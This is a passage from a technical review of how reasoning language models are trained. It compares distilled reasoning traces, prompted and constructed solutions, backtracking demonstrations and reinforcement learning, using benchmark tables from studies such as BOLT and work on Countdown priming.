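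The collection takes little from reasoning models, but what it takes is hard to replace. It uses 1,000 lists of headings and the token counts from o1's reasoning, but none of the sentences. GPT-4o did not plan any verification until it had seen those lists, and every solution follows a plan modelled on them. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also rewarded responses for being close in length to o1-mini's on the same problem. A developer without access to a reasoning model could write 1,000 outlines by hand, but nobody seems to have tested whether those would work as well.

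### Tests with images and text

Work on models that accept images as well as text offers a cleaner comparison. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) tests several kinds of constructed solution side by side, with no reasoning model involved. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5-VL-3B on image-based problems, mostly in geometry, charts and science, with the 7B and 32B versions of the same model as teachers. The constructed solutions all build on the 7B teacher's output, so the fair comparison is with that teacher's plain solutions. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of mathematical reasoning with images.

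| Data for the initial fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After RL as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 48.79 |
| Plain correct solutions, 32B teacher | 49.46 | 50.84 |
| Plain correct solutions, 7B teacher | 47.45 | 50.01 |
| Wrong solution, a fixed sentence of doubt, right solution | 47.39 | 48.72 |
| Draft, self-critique, final version | 45.87 | 49.54 |
| Description of the image, then a plain solution | 46.31 | 48.94 |

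None of the additions helped. The student trained on wrong solutions joined to right ones did no better than a model that went straight to reinforcement learning, while the student trained on plain solutions beat that model by about a point. Using a bigger teacher helped more than adding any structure. The same researchers then took 10,000 correct solutions from the 32B teacher that contained reflective phrases the teacher had written on its own, and 10,000 chosen at random, and the student trained on the random ones did better.

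Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vision-R1* that this is to be expected of "Pseudo-CoT", their term for step-by-step solutions in a human-designed format, which lack questioning and reflection. They instead collected 200,000 traces from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Because R1 cannot see images, they had another model describe each image in detail and gave R1 the description with the question. After fine-tuning on these traces and then reinforcement learning, their 7B model scored 73.5% on MathVista, one of the four benchmarks above, compared with 54.8% and 63.1% for two models trained on human-designed formats.

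We can learn little about the data from that comparison, since the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, already scored 68.1%. A better comparison is with the 7B model from the cold-start experiments, which also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It was fine-tuned only on plain solutions from a 32B non-reasoning teacher before reinforcement learning, and it scored 73.4% on MathVista. Reinforcement learning alone gave 73.5%, so the initial fine-tuning, with or without R1's traces, may not have mattered much on this benchmark.

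## Prompted data followed by further training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a student to imitate its teacher, so a weak teacher limits the student. Reinforcement learning rewards the student's own successful attempts and can make a rare behaviour common. If reinforcement learning will follow, the fine-tuning data only have to make useful behaviour frequent enough for that training to reinforce, even if the student still reasons poorly.

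### Why the starting frequency matters

Suppose a model explores and checks its work in a share $r$ of its attempts and writes a short direct solution in the rest. The chance that it explores at least once in $n$ attempts at a problem is $1-(1-r)^n$. With eight attempts, this is 0.8% for a model that explores once in 1,000 attempts and 34% for one that explores once in 20.

Gandhi and colleagues, whose experiment is described later in this section, used 1,024 attempts for each reinforcement learning update. With that many attempts, a model that explores in one of every 1,000 would explore about once per update on average, and more than a third of updates would include no exploration at all. A model that explores in one of every 20 attempts would explore about 51 times per update.

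Rarity also weakens each push toward the behaviour. Treat the choice between exploring and answering directly as a single adjustable number $z$, with $r = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let $A_1$ be the accuracy of exploring attempts and $A_0$ the accuracy of direct ones. The average reward is $J = rA_1 + (1-r)A_0$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = r(1-r)(A_1 - A_0).$$

Reinforcement learning moves $z$ roughly in proportion to this slope, which is about 48 times smaller at $r$ = 0.001 than at $r$ = 0.05. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r_0$ the starting share, the time until the model explores in half of its attempts is

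$$T = \frac{1}{\eta(A_1 - A_0)}\left[\frac{1}{r_0} - \frac{1}{1-r_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-r_0}{r_0}\right].$$

The term in brackets is about 1,013 when the behaviour starts at 1 in 1,000 and about 25 when it starts at 1 in 20, so the rarer behaviour takes 41 times as long to establish. Real training is noisier and adjusts billions of weights, but the calculation shows why a weak filter may be worth using. In the invented example from the section on filtering, rejection sampling raised the share of solutions with real backtracking from 0.5% to just under 1%. That would make almost no difference to a student that only imitates, but if the student copies those frequencies and then goes through reinforcement learning, it roughly halves the time needed to establish backtracking.

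The benefit depends on $A_1$ being larger than $A_0$. A check that only repeats the last sum does not improve accuracy, so the slope is zero however often the model performs it. Later training can therefore make up for a shortage of real checks in the data, but not for a complete lack of them.

The data can be imperfect in other ways, though. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models only on long solutions to problems the models had already mastered, and their reasoning still improved substantially. The solutions can hardly have taught the models new facts, so the gain probably came from how the solutions worked through the problems.

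### BOLT's training and scores

In BOLT, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned their students for four epochs (passes through the data) on the 220,000 filtered responses from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They then used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two responses to the same query more likely relative to the worse one.

The preference training was *online*, meaning that the pairs came from the student's own responses as it trained. For each query the student wrote eight responses, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods, the reward model favours good final answers. As in BOLT's filter, the internal thoughts affect selection only through the answers they lead to. But here the selection is repeated on the student's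 own output, so habits of thought that tend to improve answers can become more common.

The students had 7, 8 and 70 billion weights. The survey describes strong gains across this range on five benchmarks. Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench consist of open-ended requests, and a language model judges the responses. ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and MATH-500 have answers that a program can check.

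For the 8B students, Pang and colleagues report scores on WildBench and on a version of Arena-Hard that corrects for style, such as response length.

| Model | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 18.3 | 32.1 |
| BOLT, starting from the base model | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| BOLT, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.1 | 43.0 |

The run from the base model is closest in design to Du and colleagues' experiment. The resulting model scored 23 points higher than Meta's instruction-tuned model on Arena-Hard and nearly 8 points higher on WildBench. Pang and colleagues point out that Meta's model relies heavily on human-annotated data. But their generator is also an instruction-tuned model from Meta, so the student probably learned from human annotations indirectly.

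Pang and colleagues also plot a student's performance during training. They credit the fine-tuning stage with teaching a model that wrote short chains of thought to write long ones. Scores then improved throughout the online stage. Another experiment, in which they replaced DPO with three reinforcement learning methods, allows a rough estimate of how much each stage contributed. The methods were REINFORCE, a variant of it called RLOO, and *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which restricts how far each update can move the model.

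| Method in the online stage | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| RLOO | 39.7 | 38.6 |
| REINFORCE | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 37.4 | 35.1 |

If PPO did not make the fine-tuned model worse, the model scored no higher after fine-tuning alone than it did after PPO. Fine-tuning then added at most about 19 points on Arena-Hard and 3 on WildBench, and DPO added at least 7 and 8 points. Most of the 11-point total gain on WildBench would therefore come from the online stage, while fine-tuning could have supplied nearly three quarters of the 26-point total gain on Arena-Hard.

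Pang and colleagues attribute DPO's lead to noise in the reward model. DPO learns only from the best and worst of eight responses, whose scores are most reliable, while the other methods also learn from those with middling scores. This explanation would not apply to problems with checkable answers, where the reward contains little noise.

The choice of reward model mattered about as much as the choice of method. With Skywork-Reward instead of the usual ArmoRM, the student scored 51.6 on Arena-Hard and 49.2 on WildBench, and its responses grew by about a third. Pang and colleagues kept ArmoRM because they preferred concise responses and wanted to avoid a length bias in the evaluation. A reward model and a judging model probably score responses similarly, so part of the gain may come from learning to write responses that such models score highly. The tables include no student given the same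 online training with short answers, so they don't show how much the long thoughts contributed.

### Why BOLT and the contest-mathematics experiment disagree

BOLT's students improved a lot, while Du and colleagues' students only matched a larger non-reasoning model. The two experiments differ in almost every way.

| | Contest-mathematics experiment | BOLT |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
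| Student | Qwen2.5-32B, a base model | 7B, 8B and 70B, mostly instruction-tuned |
| Training data | 2,499 or 4,953 solutions to 50 problems | 220,000 responses, one per query |
| After fine-tuning | nothing | online DPO |
| Tests | 256 contest problems | judged responses, logic puzzles, MATH-500 |
| Baseline for the scores above | a specialized model with 72 billion weights | an instruction-tuned model of the same size |

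Writing a response that a judge finds helpful is a different skill from solving a contest problem. Planning beforehand should make a response more complete and better organized, which can win a judge's approval. But BOLT's students also improved on ZebraLogic and MATH-500, where style doesn't count, so the judge's preferences cannot explain all of their gains.

However, MATH-500 is much easier than Comp-Math-24-25. Toshniwal and colleagues' 8B student, trained on short solutions, matched a 70B model on MATH but solved only 3 of 30 AIME problems. BOLT's students may have the same weakness, since none of the five benchmarks is as hard as AIME.

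The disagreement also looks larger than it is because the baselines differ. Du and colleagues compared their students with a much larger model trained specially for mathematics, while BOLT's scores correspond to a comparison with a model of the student's own size. By BOLT's standard, Du and colleagues' students improved too, answering correctly in about 12% of single attempts, against 5.38% for Qwen2.5-32B with 20 QwQ traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

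BOLT also used much more data. Its student trained on 880,000 responses (four epochs over 220,000 examples), while Du and colleagues' student trained on about 51,000 in 50 updates. BOLT also had 4,400 times as many distinct queries. The extra data probably matters for general requests, where a student has to handle many kinds of task. It explains the failure on contest problems less convincingly, because 20 traces from QwQ were enough to change how Qwen2.5-32B worked.

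BOLT's teacher was also stronger relative to most of its students. An 8B student that learns from a model nine times its size can improve just by becoming more like it, whether or not the responses contain long thoughts. Du and colleagues' teacher and student were the same size and came from the same base model, so the student had much less to gain. According to the survey's summary, BOLT's 70B student also improved, even though it had no larger teacher, but online training could account for those gains.

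The explanation is unlikely to be that BOLT's generator was better at teaching backtracking. Llama-3.1-70B, the base version of that generator, backtracked little when Gandhi and colleagues tested it on a number puzzle.

The later training stage is a more plausible cause, since it may have supplied most of the gain on WildBench. Du and colleagues stopped after fine-tuning, so their result is little evidence of whether prompted solutions are a good starting point for further training. Yeo and colleagues' work on constructed solutions suggests that prompted solutions might be a usable but inferior starting point, since reinforcement learning did not close the gap between the student that began with constructed solutions and the one that began with QwQ traces. To settle this, someone would have to run the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B with and without first fine-tuning it on the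 prompted solutions.

The two groups also mean different things by reasoning. Du and colleagues mean an ability that shows up in scores on hard mathematics. Pang and colleagues mean a long chain of thought that analyses the problem, plans and reflects. On many of BOLT's queries, that amounts to planning. One sample response plans a social media campaign for cordless vacuum cleaners, a task with little to verify, and its internal thoughts list customers' frustrations, possible slogans and hashtags.

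The thoughts are less impressive where a sample calls for careful inference. One query is whether a remark that Iraq had had designs on a place since 1922 implies a second, garbled sentence, and the permitted answers are "yes", "maybe" and "no". The internal thoughts restate both sentences several times, conclude that they deal with different matters, and end with "no". They never consider "maybe", the natural answer if the sentences are unrelated. "No" may still be correct if the garbled sentence means that Iraq's interest was sudden, but the thoughts don't include that reasoning.

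Given these differences, the two results are compatible. Long thoughts from a prompted model, followed by preference training, can improve a general assistant, but prompted solutions without further training did not make a base model good at contest mathematics.

### Priming a small model with Claude's solutions

To test how much the starting model matters, Gandhi and colleagues gave two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 updates with PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

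To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' outputs: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed far more of all four than Llama. Its accuracy and its use of verification and backtracking all jumped at around update 30.

They then tried to teach Llama the behaviours it lacked. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, solve 1,200 games under each of five system prompts (instructions given to a model before a conversation). Each prompt required certain behaviours and forbade the rest. One asked for backtracking alone, three paired backtracking with one other behaviour, and one asked for all four. For each prompt, they kept 1,000 solutions for training and 200 for evaluation. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned each base model on a set of training solutions for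 five epochs, a step they call *priming*.

Primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning and longer outputs alone do not explain this, because Llama again finished at about 30–35% in controls that primed it with an empty chain of thought or with placeholder text as long as the real solutions. Priming with the empty chain of thought also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the useful behaviours it had started with.

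In the model primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning also strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. This matches the slope above, where a habit that lowers accuracy makes $A_1 - A_0$ negative and so becomes rarer. The selection was imperfect, because each of the weakened behaviours survived when paired only with backtracking.

Prompting worked here partly because Countdown makes mistakes obvious, since an attempt either reaches the target or doesn't. When a model writes "this gives 28, not 32" and goes back, the text includes the reason for going back, so a student model can learn from it. In the contest problems that Du and colleagues used, a wrong step often looks like a right one. Claude was probably also a better choice of teacher, since Gandhi and colleagues picked it because it reliably showed the behaviours they asked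 for.

The priming data and the test both came from Countdown, so the result is limited evidence about other subjects. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second experiment with more general text. They used Qwen2.5-32B to search OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for documents that show the four behaviours, which were uncommon. The same model then rewrote each document as a question, a line of thought and an answer, with instructions to keep the behaviours. For a control set, it rewrote documents that showed hardly any of them. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens.

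After further pre-training on the enriched set, Llama again matched Qwen under reinforcement learning on Countdown, but with the control set it improved little. The enriched set is only slightly larger than Du and colleagues' bigger set of prompted solutions (6.0 million tokens), and a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights wrote both. For the enriched set, however, the model only had to keep the backtracking that people had already done on the web pages, rather than come up with it itself. The instructions differed between the two sets, so some of the behaviours may still have come from the prompt. Du and colleagues also never gave their students the reinforcement learning that followed here.

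### How much backtracking the data should contain

For some tasks a program can replace the teacher. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, used solvers to write demonstrations with a chosen number of backtracks. For Countdown and Sudoku, the solver searches until it finds a solution, then writes out the successful path with wrong turns added, each followed by a return to the last good step. For Arc-1D, where the task is to find the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, the program tries hand-written rules and describes each attempt in words.

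The researchers fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on these demonstrations and then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved afterwards. The last two columns are for 2 and 3 backtracks on Arc-1D and Countdown, and for 5 and 10 on Sudoku.

| Task and student | None | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
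| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc-1D, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

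Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking: no backtracks for Arc-1D, one for Countdown, and five or more for Sudoku. The Countdown result has the strongest support. One backtrack worked best for all three students and for the newer Qwen3.5-2B, which solved 47.6% of games with one backtrack and 35.2% with none.

The Sudoku results are erratic. Qwen2.5-3B solved no puzzles after training on demonstrations with one or ten backtracks, but 28.9% of them after training with five. The zeros look more like collapsed training runs than part of a smooth relation between backtracking and accuracy. Length may have contributed, because the model's Sudoku outputs averaged more than 7,000 tokens whenever the demonstrations included backtracks, and training allowed at most 8,000.

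Training on bad demonstrations before reinforcement learning can be worse than using none. Qwen2.5-3B solved 47.9% of Countdown games with reinforcement learning alone, but 38.9% when it first trained on demonstrations with no backtracks and 32.4% when the demonstrations had three. The demonstrations without backtracks have the same flaw as the edited solutions in the previous section. The solver searched before it wrote anything, so the text goes straight to the right first move without showing how to find it, and a model that imitates it has to guess.

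After training, Qwen2.5-3B's outputs on Countdown averaged 796 tokens if it had seen one-backtrack demonstrations and 109 if it had seen none. One such demonstration is only a few lines long. It reaches 153, notes that this is not the target, goes back a step and finds the answer. The model seems to have learned from these examples that it could go back, and reinforcement learning then led it to do so many times in one solution. This is close to the ideal case for imperfect data, because later training developed a behavior that the short demonstrations had only introduced.

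Two further tests show that warm-up solutions can help even when their answers are wrong, but they have to address the problem they are paired with. The researchers collected solutions from models already trained by reinforcement learning, separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones, and used each group to warm up a fresh model. The incorrect solutions worked about as well as the correct ones on most tasks. When the researchers instead shuffled the solver's demonstrations, so that each puzzle came with the solution to a different one, reinforcement learning made almost no progress. For Countdown and Arc-1D, the reward rose slightly during the first 60 to 80 updates and then stalled.

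Solvers exist for few subjects, so Cai and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on the MATH problems. They had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much stronger model from 2026, rewrite each reference solution to include one mistake, its discovery and a return to the correct path. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct solved 25.74% of problems after a warm-up on the rewritten solutions and further training, compared with 20.78% when the warm-up used the originals.

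Du and colleagues' merging prompt asked for nearly the same thing, with three to six planted mistakes, but it brought no benefit. The later training may explain the difference, but Cai and colleagues' rewriting model was also far stronger, and they describe their procedure as distillation from it. The student is also tiny, so the result is only weak evidence that correcting planted mistakes can help before reinforcement learning.

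### A prompted cold start in a current model

Developers of large reasoning models also use the cold start to prepare models for reinforcement learning. For Qwen3, Alibaba used few examples and few training steps at this stage because it wanted to establish only basic reasoning patterns before reinforcement learning. The examples came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

DeepSeek relied on a prompt when training DeepSeek-V3.2, a reasoning model released in December 2025, to use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter in the middle of its reasoning. It had examples of long reasoning without tools and examples of tool use without reasoning, but it needed the two together. The reasoning examples came with a system prompt that asked the model to reason before answering, and the tool examples came with one that explained how to call the tools. DeepSeek then wrote a system prompt that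 asked for several tool calls within the reasoning, assuming that the model followed instructions well enough to combine the two skills.

The model managed this only occasionally, and DeepSeek warns that the reasoning in these outputs may not be robust. DeepSeek accepted them because the occasional success gave reinforcement learning a starting point. The training that followed used about 85,000 tasks in which the model had to search, write software, run code or use other tools.

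For the general tool-use tasks, DeepSeek kept only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, since a task it never solves produces no successful attempt to reward. A task the model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average would have a 9.5% chance of passing this test, and one it solves once in 20 would have a 99.4% chance.

DeepSeek needed less from its prompt than Du and colleagues did. DeepSeek's model could already reason at length and call tools, so the prompt only had to get it to do both together. Du and colleagues needed their prompts to get the long reasoning itself from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

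## Which properties of reasoning traces carry over to the student

Fine-tuning on 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview changed how Qwen2.5-32B solves contest problems, but fine-tuning on thousands of prompted solutions did not. The two kinds of text differ in many ways, including length, wording, order and the number of failed attempts, so this result alone doesn't show which difference matters. To find out, researchers have usually altered one property of real traces, trained a student on the altered traces and checked whether its score fell. If students do as well without a property, its absence probably isn't why prompted solutions fail to teach reasoning.

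### Phrases, difficulty and variety

Phrases such as "but wait" are the easiest property to test. Du and colleagues deleted the ten most frequent ones from 50 QwQ traces, which shortened the average trace by about 150 tokens. They also tested the variety and difficulty of the problems, keeping the number of traces at 50. To test variety, they used 50 problems with one trace each, 25 with two, or 10 with five. To test difficulty, they used five correct traces for each of 10 easy, 10 medium or 10 hard problems, rated by how often QwQ solved them in 512 attempts. It solved the easy ones at least 70% of the time and the hard ones at most 30%.

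| Training set (50 QwQ traces) | pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 problems | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| 50 problems, ten phrases removed | 18.70% | 33.20% |
| 25 problems | 20.87% | 33.59% |
| 10 problems | 21.19% | 33.20% |
| 10 easy problems | 21.20% | 31.64% |
| 10 medium problems | 20.95% | 34.38% |
| 10 hard problems | 19.38% | 35.94% |

The students solved between 81 and 92 of the 256 test problems by majority vote, a spread that chance could easily produce. Students trained on prompted solutions solved only 37 or 38, even though the prompts for those solutions had explicitly asked for the phrases. The phrases therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient.

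Difficulty and variety could hardly have caused the gap, because the prompted solutions answer the same 50 problems. The filter favoured easy problems, but traces for those problems worked as well for training as the others. This may be because reasoning models explore even when they have little need to. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that such models re-examine their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. A non-reasoning teacher lacks this habit, so its solutions to easy problems may still be poor training data.

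### Altered content and altered order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, ran the same kind of test on a larger scale and with harsher alterations. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct QwQ traces for mathematics problems. Some alterations changed the content of the steps by introducing wrong final answers, substituting random digits, or removing reasoning phrases. Others changed the sequence of steps. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct divided each trace into steps, starting a new one at each self-check, backtrack or other break in the reasoning. The researchers then shuffled some of the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces. They did not change the finished solution at the end of each response.

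| Training data | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Unaltered traces | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| All reasoning phrases removed | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7% | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3% | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 26.7% | 53.5% |
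| All steps deleted | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| 67% of steps from other traces | 20.0% | 52.0% |
| All steps from other traces | 10.0% | 44.5% |

The four tests are MATH-500, AIME 2024, a 2023 contest with 40 problems, and OlympiadBench. Randomizing 70% of the digits lowered the average score by 4.3 points, shuffling two thirds of the steps lowered it by 9.1, and replacing them with steps from other traces lowered it by 14.3. A single AIME problem changes the average by 0.8 points, so differences of two or three points mean little. Li and colleagues report an average of 56.7% for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2%.

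A student can pick up the style of reasoning without the ability. After training on traces in which every step came from elsewhere, a student wrote 5,304 tokens per AIME problem, with 44 reasoning phrases, while the untrained model wrote 825 tokens and no such phrases. The student solved three of the 30 problems, compared with five for the untrained model. After training on fully shuffled traces, a student opened more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

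Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. This understates the role of content, because a student trained on wholly random digits could no longer do mathematics, and a trace with a wrong answer may still consist mostly of sound steps. Their evidence on structure is also less relevant to prompted solutions than it looks, since shuffled text unsurprisingly teaches badly because it is incoherent, while prompted solutions are coherent.

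If prompted solutions are short solutions with remarks added, two results are closer comparisons. Deleting all the steps from a reasoning model's traces removes the exploration and leaves correct, clearly explained solutions, but training on these left the student worse than no training at all. Training on ordinary short solutions from a public collection gave even worse results, averaging 43.8%.

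*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that trimming contiguous stretches of a trace can make learning more effective, because traces are so redundant. One long cut breaks the argument in only one place, unlike scattered cuts.

In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) also cut traces, but chose what to cut by its role. A language model divided each trace into separate approaches and checks, grouped the similar ones, and marked those that ended in error. Removing only the repeated approaches raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on AIME 2024 from 33.3% to 40.0% with QwQ traces, and from 46.7% to 53.3% with R1 traces. Also removing the wrong approaches and mistaken steps, while keeping the path to the right answer, lowered the scores to 33.3% and 40.0%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost about as much, and an 8-billion-parameter one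 gave mixed results.

AIME has too few problems for any one of these changes to be reliable, but most are in the same direction, and MATH-500 scores also fell for the two larger students. Failed attempts seem to be worth keeping. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because they add variety to the approaches a student sees, and because the trace later corrected many of the deleted errors. Most prompted solutions probably go straight to the answer, so they lack both the variety and the corrected errors.

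### Habits or facts

Yu and colleagues ask whether students learn mathematics from long solutions or from a way of working. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode switched off, attempted 3,000 problems 16 times each. It produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones, averaging 1,337 tokens. The researchers trained students on either the correct or the wrong solutions and averaged their scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

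| Student | Before | Correct solutions only | Wrong solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across all runs, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the gain that training on correct ones did. The students did not simply memorize the mistakes. When tested on its own training problems, the Qwen3-4B-Base student improved by 21.5 points after training on wrong solutions and by 23.3 after training on correct ones.

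Three more experiments limit what the students could have learned about particular problems:

- *Few problems.* The teacher made about 64,000 attempts in every condition, spread over anything from 500 problems to 16,000. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.8% at both extremes after training on the correct ones, and three other students also changed little.
- *Mastered problems.* The researchers kept only the problems that a student had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. That left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. Solutions to these improved the students about as much as the same quantity of solutions to 3,000 random problems.
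- *Another subject.* After training on science questions alone, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 19.1% to 44.6% in mathematics, or to 43.7% if the solutions were wrong.

Yu and colleagues conclude that long solutions mainly teach a model to organize what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work, which they call the Behavioral Hypothesis. Li and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence for this. They fine-tuned their student with LoRA, a method that changes only a small part of a model's weights and that earlier research had found poor at teaching facts. With 7,000 QwQ traces, LoRA worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Students also gained little from traces if, before training, they could rarely solve the test problems in several attempts. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from work on small training sets, which succeed only when the skill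 is already within the model's reach.

It is unclear how far this explains the failure of prompted solutions. Most of Yu and colleagues' wrong solutions are nearly right. The one they print starts a product at the second factor instead of the first and is otherwise correct. Fully flawed solutions do substantial harm. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on correct solutions mixed in varying proportions with model-written ones full of invented formulas. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed and 8% when all were.

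The habits Yu and colleagues have in mind are broad and include breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through to the end, both of which also appear in ordinary worked solutions. When they replaced the teacher with Gemma3-12B-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google, Qwen3-4B-Base still rose from 19.1% to 38.5%. Part of that gain may come from the base model simply learning to finish a solution and state its answer. Du and colleagues asked whether a student could overtake a much larger model on hard problems, and the comparison between shorter and longer solutions is better evidence on that question.

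The researchers trained students on short solutions from a public collection (426 tokens on average), on the 1,337-token solutions above, and on traces that Qwen3-4B wrote with its reasoning mode on (9,062 tokens).

| Student | MATH: 426 | MATH: 1,337 | MATH: 9,062 | AIME 2024: 426 | AIME 2024: 1,337 | AIME 2024: 9,062 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.7% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 3.3% | 12.3% | 24.4% |
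| Qwen3-14B-Base | 61.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 2.9% | 17.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 71.5% | 79.3% | 1.7% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.3% | 59.8% | 58.2% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |

On MATH, the medium solutions already brought most of the improvement. On AIME, the long traces roughly doubled the scores of the two Qwen3 students and raised the other two students' scores by about half. The comparison is rough because the sets differ in problems and quantity as well as length. Still, it suggests that medium-length solutions, only slightly longer than Du and colleagues' prompted ones, can teach orderly work, and that hard contest problems need something more that the long traces contain. One clue from word counts is that "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" are prominent in the long set, while the medium set has only a scattering of words like "try" and "possible".

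### Staged and real corrections

If the missing ingredient is exploration, its source should matter. The corrections in Du and colleagues' merged solutions were *staged*, because the editing model already had the right answer. A correction is *real* if the writer made the mistake while searching and something found along the way exposed it. Suppose the problem is to find every rectangle with whole-number sides whose area equals its perimeter. Here are two invented solutions, the first with a staged mistake:

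> Suppose the rectangle is a square with side x. Then x² = 4x, so x = 4. Wait, I shouldn't assume it is a square. Let the sides be x and y. Then xy = 2x + 2y, which is the same as (x − 2)(y − 2) = 4. So the rectangles are 4 by 4 and 3 by 6.

And one with a real mistake:

> A square with side x needs x² = 4x, so 4 by 4 works. Maybe that is the only one. If I make one side 3, the other should fail. Solving 3y = 6 + 2y gives y = 6, and 3 by 6 has area 18 and perimeter 18, so it works too. I was wrong to consider only squares. I'll try the other sides in order. Sides 1 and 2 have no solution. Side 5 gives 10/3. Side 6 gives 3, which is the same rectangle again. Beyond 6, the other side is always between 2 and 3, so it is never a whole number and there are no more solutions.

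Both solutions are correct, about equally long, and change direction once. In the staged version, the factorization appears complete because the writer had it from the start. In the real version, the writer tests a guess, the test fails, and the failure determines what to try next.

Du and colleagues describe a similar contrast in the order of whole solutions. A model solving a problem might find that angle A equals angle B, then that B equals C, and only then that the triangle is equilateral. A person usually solves the problem informally first and then writes it up, often stating the conclusion before the steps that led to it. The write-up can be correct without showing how anyone would have found the solution.

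There is only indirect evidence that training results depend on whether the model saw the answer while writing its solutions. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) compares three ways of getting correct solutions to problems that a model had failed at first. In two, the model sees the known answer as guidance while it writes. In the third, called DART, the model returns to selected steps of its failed attempt, tries two alternatives at each and continues to the end, and the answer is used only to check the result. Students trained on DART's solutions did best in five of six evaluations, including all four on AIME problems. However, the training sets differed in size and covered different problems, so seeing the answer may not explain the results.

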